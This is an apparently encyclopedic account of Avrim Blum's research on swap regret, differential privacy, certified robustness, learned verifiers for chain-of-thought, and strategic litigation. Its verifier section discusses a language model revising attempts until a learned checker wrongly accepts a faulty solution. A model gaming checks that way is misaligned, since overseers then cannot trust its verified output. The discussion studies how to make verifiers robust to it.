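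For example, with two actions, copy 1 might recommend them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and copy 2 with 0.3 and 0.7. The solution is p = (0.75, 0.25), since 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. If action 1 loses 1 and action 2 loses nothing, the combined learner's expected loss is 0.75. Copy 1's share is 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 and copy 2's is 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075, which add up to 0.75.

The proof depends on this equality. On its own share of the losses, each copy's loss exceeds that of any fixed action by at most its external regret. Adding up these N bounds shows that the combined learner's actual loss is at most the loss it would have had after any set of swaps, plus the N external regrets. Because the copies share a single stream of losses, good simple learners give a swap regret of order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$, only about √N times the best bound for external regret.

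Gilles Stoltz and Gábor Lugosi independently found a different conversion in 2005. Both methods require a finite list of actions, a restriction that Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023) removed in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*.

### Why such players approach an equilibrium

Swap regret matters in games because it is connected to correlated equilibrium, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. The usual example is a traffic light, which gives one driver green and the other red. Each driver does best by obeying as long as the other does. In general, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player only their own part. The random rule is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the advice.

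Suppose players have repeated a game T times, and a mediator picks one past round at random and tells each player to repeat their action from that round. A player can deviate from this advice by following a rule such as "when told A, play C". The rule's average gain is the total that the same swap would have gained over the past rounds, divided by T. So if no player's swap regret exceeds R, no player can gain more than R/T on average. With Blum and Mansour's method, R grows more slowly than T, so the possible gain shrinks towards zero as T increases.

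Low external regret means only that a player could not have gained much by ignoring the mediator and always playing one action. That is enough in two-player zero-sum games, but not in general. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or agree on anything in advance. But the theorem describes the record of play as a whole, and the players' behaviour may keep changing from round to round.

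Real commuters see only how long their own route took. Blum and Mansour extended the method to this case, but the bound on the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows by a factor of about N².

### Answering questions with noise

Blum's work on privacy began with a similar question about how much a series of answers reveals. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that a database cannot give reasonably accurate answers to many arbitrary questions and still protect the privacy of the people in it. Someone who can ask how many people in each of many overlapping groups have a disease can combine the answers to work out who has it.

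In *Practical Privacy* (2005), Blum, Dwork and colleagues therefore limited the number of questions. In their framework, SuLQ (short for "sub-linear queries"), a trusted administrator answers questions such as "how many records meet this condition?" and adds random noise to each answer. For T questions, the noise typically needs to be about √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the n records are a sample from a larger population, a count already has a sampling error of about √n, so the noise adds less error than sampling does as long as T is far below n.

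Blum, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and Nissim also showed that noisy counts and sums are enough to run several standard learning algorithms. One is k-means, which sorts points into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest of k centres, moving each centre to the average of its points, and repeating. Each round needs only the number of points in each cluster and the sum of their coordinates, so the algorithm can run without revealing which centre is nearest to a particular person, which would breach privacy. For five clusters in two dimensions, that takes 15 noisy answers per round. The centres stay accurate as long as the number of points in every cluster is much larger than the typical size of the noise. A new algorithm that accesses the data only through these noisy answers does not need a new privacy proof.

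The 2005 paper measured privacy by how far the answers could shift an attacker's belief about one person, even if the attacker knew everyone else's record. In 2006 Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith published the definition that became standard. A randomised method A is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible outputs,

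$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[A(D') \in S].$$

With ε = 0.1, $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105. If a result has a 50% chance when a person's record is in the database, its chance is between 45% and 55% when the record is not. The method may still reveal that smoking is linked to lung cancer, since that conclusion hardly depends on any one record.

### Synthetic data

Under SuLQ, the limit on questions applies to all users together, and once they reach it, the administrator can never answer again. *A Learning Theory Approach to Non-Interactive Database Privacy* (2008), which Blum wrote with his doctoral students Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth, proposed instead releasing a synthetic database of invented records, which anyone could query without limit. Dinur and Nissim had ruled out accurate answers to every possible question, so the three chose in advance a large class of questions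 about what fraction of the records meets some condition.

Their method starts from the fact that a small database can answer many questions almost as well as a large one. Suppose each record has 20 yes-or-no entries, there are a million questions, and errors of up to 10 percentage points are acceptable. By the standard bounds for random samples, some set of about 2,900 records answers all million questions to within 5 points. The method considers every possible database of that size and scores each by its worst error on the million questions, compared with the n real records. It then picks one at random with probability proportional to

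$$e^{-\varepsilon n \cdot (\text{worst error})/2}.$$

Changing one real record changes any worst error by at most 1/n, so it can change the probability of each choice by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, as the definition requires. Databases with large errors far outnumber the good ones, but each is exponentially less likely, and with enough real records the good ones win. If X is the set of possible records, C the class of questions and α the permitted error, the number of real records needed is at most a constant times

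$$\frac{\log|X| \cdot \log|C|}{\alpha^3 \varepsilon}.$$

With ε = 1, the proof requires about 1.6 million records for the million questions in the example. For a billion questions it requires about 2.4 million, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. Under the same definition of privacy, adding separate noise to each answer would require ten million records for a million questions, and ten billion for a billion questions, to keep the typical error at 10 points.

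The method's main drawback is speed, since in the example it has to score about $2^{58,000}$ candidate databases, which no computer could do. Blum, Ligett and Roth found a fast method for questions about how many values lie in a given range, if the values have limited precision. They also proved that no differentially private method can usefully answer even these questions when the values can be arbitrary real numbers.

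In the journal version, Blum, Ligett and Roth report later evidence that the slowness is largely unavoidable. In 2011 Jonathan Ullman and Salil Vadhan showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no fast method can produce accurate synthetic data even for questions about pairs of entries, such as how many people smoke and have asthma. A fast method can release noisy answers to all those questions as a list, so the difficulty comes from requiring the output to be a database. Moritz Hardt and Guy Rothblum avoided the search through whole databases in *A Multiplicative Weights Mechanism for Privacy Preserving Data Analysis* (2010). Their method keeps one weight for each possible record, about a million in the example. Whenever its current estimate disagrees with a noisy answer, it corrects the weights much as weighted majority does.

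### Awards

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) gave its 2021 Kanellakis Award, for theoretical work with practical effect, to Blum, Dinur, Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Contributors to the Development of Differential Privacy Receive 2021 Kanellakis Award* says they were honored for "separate but related work". The ACM's citation, quoted in the blog post *Differential Privacy* (2022), traces the foundations of differential privacy to papers from 2003 to 2006. Blum's contribution among them is the SuLQ paper. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith won the 2017 Gödel Prize for the 2006 paper that defined differential privacy.

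The ACM had already made Blum a Fellow in 2007. He also received Carnegie Mellon's Herbert Simon Teaching Award.

### Doctoral students

Blum lists 23 former doctoral students on his web page, 20 from Carnegie Mellon and three from Chicago. Several of them extended his work on online learning. Santosh Vempala, who graduated in 1997, and Adam Kalai, who graduated in 2001, found a method for problems with too many options to weight separately, such as all the paths through a network. The learner adds random amounts to the past losses and takes the path with the lowest total. Martin Zinkevich proved in 2003 that a learner choosing among a continuous range of options can keep its regret low by repeatedly shifting its choice slightly in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. He later helped to develop a regret-based method for poker.

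John Langford created Vowpal Wabbit, a widely used open-source program for online learning, and worked on it at Yahoo and Microsoft. Brendan McMahan, whom Geoffrey Gordon co-advised, went to Google and helped introduce federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on their own data and send back only changes to the model. McMahan and colleagues then added differential privacy to this method, since even these changes can reveal something about a user.

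Maria-Florina Balcan, who graduated in 2008, is Cadence Design Systems Professor of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon. Her early work, including the 2004 paper on co-training, was on learning with few labels. With Langford and Alina Beygelzimer, she showed that a learner can need fewer labels if it chooses which examples to have labelled, even when no available rule fits the data perfectly. The ACM gave her its 2019 Grace Murray Hopper Award for this work. She has also developed a theory of how to tune algorithms using typical examples of the problems they will be used to solve.

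Ligett joined Caltech and later the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and Roth joined the University of Pennsylvania. Roth wrote the standard textbook on differential privacy with Dwork. Both he and Ligett have also studied how differential privacy can make repeated analysis of one data set more reliable. Analysts who keep reusing the same data, choosing new questions based on earlier answers, will eventually find patterns that exist only in that sample. Differentially private answers limit this because they depend so little on individual records.

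Nika Haghtalab, whom Blum and Ariel Procaccia co-advised, joined the faculty at the University of California, Berkeley. Some learning problems that are easy with random examples become impossible when an opponent picks each example. Haghtalab, Tim Roughgarden and Abhishek Shetty showed that a little randomness in the opponent's choices makes these problems about as easy as ordinary PAC learning.

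Kalai and Vempala now also study why language models confidently state falsehoods. Vempala is a Distinguished Professor at Georgia Tech, and Kalai worked at OpenAI from 2023 to 2026. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), they considered arbitrary facts that a model cannot infer from others, such as birthdays. They proved that if a model's probabilities match real frequencies, it will invent such facts at a rate close to the share that appear exactly once in its training data, even if that data contains no errors.

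This result concerns models before any training to correct them. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang argued that hallucinations persist partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. They proposed that tests state a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure. Kalai left OpenAI in 2026 to co-found the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence.

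The three former students from Chicago are Kevin Stangl, Han Shao and Naren Manoj. Blum's page also lists five current students, including Keziah Naggita, whom the roboticist Matt Walter co-advises, and Kavya Ravichandran, who has since completed a thesis. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026), Ravichandran studies when to persist with or give up on an option that improves with practice.

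Ravichandran's thesis acknowledgments describe in some detail how Blum supervises, though acknowledgments seldom contain complaints. The two met every week. In the early years Ravichandran would bring "vague ideas and connections", which Blum treated as creative and useful while steering the conversation towards something they could work on. Ravichandran soon began to study how Blum did this, and describes him as a leader who is "humble and quick to help".

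## The Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, 2017–2026

Blum left Carnegie Mellon in 2017 to become chief academic officer of the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC). The Toyota Technological Institute, a small engineering school in Nagoya, Japan, founded TTIC as an independent institute, and it opened in 2003. Its researchers work mainly on algorithms, machine learning, and AI for language, speech, vision and robotics. Nine students received doctorates in September 2025, a record for TTIC at the time.

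### Posts, funding and a family gift

TTIC depends on endowment income and research grants. According to TTIC's *Timeline*, the carmaker Toyota committed $102 million to the endowment in instalments from 2002 to 2015, and gave another $65 million without restrictions in 2014. The Toyota Technological Institute in Nagoya pledged $90 million in 2005.

A chief academic officer, often called a provost, usually oversees the faculty, teaching and research at an American institution. David McAllester, who helped prove the 2001 error bound for co-training, had held the post at TTIC since 2002. In 2023 Manuel and Lenore Blum gave TTIC its first substantial private donation, which created its first endowed chairs. McAllester received the Lenore Blum chair, and Julia Chuzhoy, who works on algorithms, the Manuel Blum chair. Nati Srebro, a machine learning theorist, took over McAllester's chair in 2025.

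TTIC was already looking for a new president early in 2025. An advertisement in the *Journal of Blacks in Higher Education* gave a deadline of 21 February for applications. President Matthew Turk left later that year, and the trustees voted unanimously to make Blum interim president from 1 September. TTIC's *News* gave the term as one to two years. Blum also remained chief academic officer, and Blum's web page still listed both posts in late November 2026.

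Blum also co-directs the Institute for Data, Econometrics, Algorithms, and Learning (IDEAL), a multi-institution collaboration funded by the National Science Foundation. He wrote the textbook *Foundations of Data Science* with John Hopcroft and Ravindran Kannan. In 2024 he, the TTIC students Gene Li and Naren Manoj, and other co-authors won an Outstanding Paper award at the learning theory conference ALT. Neither Blum's web page nor his TTIC biography includes his views on the risks or governance of AI.

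### Learning from biased data

Much of Blum's research at TTIC concerns settings that violate PAC learning's assumption of a single, fixed source of examples. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) studied training data that misrepresent a disadvantaged group. Suppose the best rule would give loans to 100 people from that group, of whom 70 would repay and 30 would not. If two thirds of the good borrowers are missing from the data, about 23 remain against 30 defaulters, and the rule that fits the data best rejects the whole group. The Equal Opportunity constraint requires a rule to accept the same share of good borrowers from each group. Rejecting the whole disadvantaged group would therefore require rejecting every good borrower in the majority, which causes more errors than it avoids. Blum and Stangl proved that under this constraint, the rule with the fewest errors on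 the biased data is the best rule for the real population. This holds even if most of the group's good borrowers are missing or wrongly recorded as defaulters, provided that the group is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule errs on less than a third of people. The proof also assumes unlimited data, equal shares of good borrowers in both groups, and errors that are random and equally common in both. Requiring equal acceptance rates does not work, because the missing borrowers make the correct rule look unequal. Sharma (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the result to other constraints and to arbitrary data distributions, if the best rule is fair and sufficiently robust.

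### Why random smoothing fails on large images

An attacker can make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing each pixel too slightly to notice. Researchers proposed many defences that worked in tests, but attackers then found ways around them. Certified robustness would end this cycle because it is a proof that no small change to a given input can change the classifier's answer.

Random smoothing can provide such proofs for any classifier. The program adds random noise to the image, classifies the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most frequent answer. Suppose 75% of the noisy copies are classified as "cat" and 25% as "dog". A small alteration of the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. If the shift changes no outcome's probability by more than 20 percentage points, "cat" still gets at least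 55% and remains the most frequent answer. In practice, the program estimates these percentages from a sample, so its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

With bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise of standard deviation σ, scores of 75% and 25% certify the answer against any alteration shorter than 0.67σ, where length is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. But researchers most often assume that an attacker can change every value in the image by up to some amount ε. In an image with d values, such an alteration can be as long as ε√d.

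A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 255. A change of 8 in every value has a length of about 3,100, so at these scores the certificate requires σ to be about 4,600, which would completely obscure the picture. Even if "cat" won 99.99% of the votes, σ would have to be about 830.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, who worked out the Gaussian guarantee in 2019, suspected that other kinds of noise might give similar guarantees against other kinds of attack. Blum, Travis Dick, Naren Manoj and Hongyang Zhang proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) that no kind of noise avoids the problem when an attack may change every value.

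Their proof starts from the fact that smoothing has to work for every possible classifier. If an alteration shifted the noise in an easily detected way, some classifier would change its answer. Every permitted shift must therefore be hard to detect, which is only possible if the noise is widely spread. For example, if a shift of length s changes no probability by more than 10 points, then no interval of length s can contain more than 10% of the noise. The interval from −2s to 2s contains at most 40%, so the noise is larger than 2s in magnitude at least 60% of the time.

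This applies in every direction in which the attacker can move. With two values, the attacker can add ε to both, or add ε to one and subtract it from the other, and these two directions are perpendicular. With d values, there are at least d/2 perpendicular directions, each allowing a shift of at least $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/2}$. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared amounts of noise in perpendicular directions add up, so the total is at least proportional to $\varepsilon^2d^2$. That is $\varepsilon^2 d$ per value, so the typical noise in each value grows with √d. Blum and colleagues then removed the noisiest value and repeated the argument on the rest, which showed that at least 99% of the values need this much noise.

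For the photograph, their formula gives typical noise of at least 155 per value if the certificate must hold whenever the winner leads by more than 50 points. The gap between 155 and 4,600 is partly because they did not try to find the best constants. But even 155 is more than half the range of a pixel value. Both figures grow with √d, so Gaussian noise is optimal up to a constant factor. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) appeared the same month and reached a similar conclusion.

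Blum and colleagues also tested smoothing on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images with 3,072 values each. Their network classified 78.8% of unaltered test images correctly, and they could certify a correct answer for 62.6% against changes of up to 2 per value. The best earlier method in their comparison certified 60.8%. Although the images were small and the permitted changes tiny, they considered both certified rates too low for security-critical uses, for which they suggested at least 70%.

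The theorem does not cover proofs that use knowledge of a particular network. Blum and colleagues also suggested compressing images to fewer values before adding noise, but left open whether this would work.

### Checking a chain of reasoning

Language models often write out a chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer, and one wrong step can make everything after it wrong. Balcan, Blum, Zhiyuan Li and Dravyansh Sharma (2025) studied how many examples it takes to learn a verifier, a checker for these steps, in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, which they presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that year. Their verifier takes the problem and the steps so far as input, and accepts or rejects the latest step. It runs after every step, so its first rejection marks the first error.

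A simple verifier learns from random correct and faulty solutions, with the first wrong step marked in each faulty one. As in ordinary PAC learning, any candidate verifier that agrees with all the examples will do, and the same 369 examples are enough for a million candidates. For infinite classes of candidates, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 100 steps to 10,000 only doubles the main term.

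This guarantee is of little use if a language model keeps trying until the verifier accepts. If the verifier has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each faulty solution, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 is 64%. The real risk may be higher, because the model revises its attempts in response to the verifier, and they may stop resembling the training examples.

For most problems, a trustable verifier must reject every faulty solution the model could submit. It learns from random problems and a "gold standard" source of correct solutions. If each problem has only a few correct solutions, the learner receives all of them and generates the wrong steps itself. Suppose a problem has one correct solution of 10 steps, and there are 1,000 possible steps. At each point the learner marks the other 999 as wrong, which gives 9,990 negative examples. These are enough because every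 faulty solution has a first wrong step, and the verifier only has to catch that one. The bound is again 369, this time on the number of problems.

If a problem has many correct solutions, the learner may see only one of them, chosen at random, and no faulty ones. Balcan and colleagues' method then keeps every candidate verifier that accepts all the solutions seen so far, and accepts a new solution only if all these candidates do. The right verifier is always among them, so the method never accepts a faulty solution. However, it rejects some correct ones and may need far more data. The table gives the number of examples that their proofs show are enough for a million candidates, with 99% confidence.

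| Verifier | Training data | Guarantee | Sufficient number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Random solutions with the first fault marked | Right on 95% of new solutions from the same source | 369 solutions |
| Trustable, few correct solutions | Problems with all their correct solutions | On 95% of new problems, accepts exactly the correct solutions | 369 problems |
| Trustable, many correct solutions | One random correct solution per problem | Accepts no faulty solution, and on 95% of new problems accepts at least 90% of correct ones | About 139 million problems |

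In the worst case, the third kind of training requires at least 250,000 examples, whatever the method. In one such case, all possible solutions fall into a million groups, exactly one group is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different group. A correct example only shows that its own group is sound, so after 250,000 examples at least three quarters of the groups remain untested. A verifier that accepts even half of the correct solutions must accept many untested groups, and the probability that the faulty group is among them is at least a third.

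Some classes of verifiers are much easier to learn. If there are 20 axioms and each candidate permits a different subset of them, there are about a million candidates, but the number of examples needed is proportional to the number of axioms. The learner permits just the axioms that appear in the correct solutions it is given. The team corrected the original proof of the general bound for many correct solutions after Feras Saad found a problem in it.

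All these guarantees assume that a perfect verifier is among the candidates and that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. A trustable verifier may also reject valid reasoning that the gold standard does not include. With few correct solutions, the method needs a limited list of possible steps, which is hard to provide for ordinary language. If each problem has a single gold-standard solution, a verifier that catches every departure from it immediately can also be used to solve the problem, by trying each possible first step until the verifier accepts one, then each second step, and so on. This takes at most 10,000 checks in the example above. Learning such a verifier is therefore about as hard as learning to solve the problems. A weaker verifier, which only has to reject a faulty solution by its last step, can be much easier to build than a solver.

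Balcan and colleagues proposed learned verifiers partly because language models in 2025 could not solve complex problems in the formal languages that proof checkers require. That is no longer true in mathematics, where OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a certificate for the proof checker Lean. Learned verifiers are still useful for reasoning that is hard to translate into a formal language.

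### Strategic litigation

*A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses learning theory to analyse how a lawyer can influence a legal rule by choosing which cases to bring. Strategic litigation aims to set a precedent that affects later cases. *Brown v. Board of Education*, for example, challenged school segregation to undermine racial segregation in general. Such a lawyer influences the rule itself, whereas a model that revises its answers until a verifier accepts them exploits a rule that someone has already learned. Melissa Dutz, one of Blum's current doctoral students, and Shao wrote the paper with Blum and Aloni Cohen of the University of Chicago. It won a best paper award at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing whose steering committee includes Blum.

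Their model has a high court that decides cases by a fixed rule, and a lower court that learns its own rule from the high court's past decisions. The litigator knows the high court's rule and how the lower court learns, and picks cases for the high court so that the lower court will decide future cases as the litigator wants.

In the simplest version, each case is a point on a line, and the lower court decides it the same way as the nearest precedent. For example, noise complaints might range from 0 (barely audible) to 1 (deafening). The high court rules for the plaintiff above 0.5, while the litigator wants plaintiffs to win above 0.3. Plaintiffs have so far lost a case at 0 and won one at 0.9, so the lower court's dividing line is halfway between them, at 0.45. If the litigator brings a case at 0.6 and wins, the line moves to 0.3, where the litigator wants it. The lower court now rules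 for plaintiffs between 0.3 and 0.5, where the high court would rule against them.

A badly chosen case does lasting damage. Suppose the litigator had instead brought a case at 0.4, where they think the plaintiff deserves to win. The high court would have ruled against the plaintiff and moved the line to 0.65. Even a later win just above 0.5 could lower the line only to about 0.45.

A litigator can also benefit from losing on purpose. Suppose there are no precedents and the lower court always rules for the plaintiff. The litigator wants plaintiffs to win only below 0.1, but the high court lets them win only above 0.1. The litigator brings a case at 0.05 and loses, so the lower court now rules against every plaintiff. If cases are evenly spread, the litigator considers 10% of the lower court's rulings wrong, down from 90%.

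Choosing the most helpful case at each step can fail completely. Suppose the litigator agrees with the high court, which rules for plaintiffs between 0.1 and 0.2 and again above 0.5. With a loss at 0 and a win at 1 as precedents, the lower court draws its line at 0.5 and errs only between 0.1 and 0.2. No single new case reduces this error, and most increase it. A win at 0.15, for instance, would make the lower court rule for almost every plaintiff. But four cases, at 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.75, would together remove the error.

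Dutz and colleagues gave a fast algorithm that finds the best set of cases when only certain ones are available. It goes through the available cases from left to right and, for each one, records the lowest error achievable when that case is the rightmost one chosen. Adding a case further to the right doesn't change any rulings to the left of the previous rightmost case, so the algorithm can reuse the recorded results. With 1,000 available cases, it compares about 500,000 pairs instead of $2^{1000}$ sets.

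They also studied cases described by several features, where the lower court separates wins from losses with a straight boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest precedents. If the litigator can bring any imaginable case, two are enough to produce any achievable boundary. To be achievable, a boundary must differ from the high court's by an angle of less than 90 degrees and must not conflict with existing precedents.

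Dutz and colleagues call the model "highly stylized" and do not claim that it describes American courts. Real litigators cannot be sure how a high court will rule, and their opponents also bring cases. High courts also explain their decisions, which gives lower courts more information than a list of wins and losses would.
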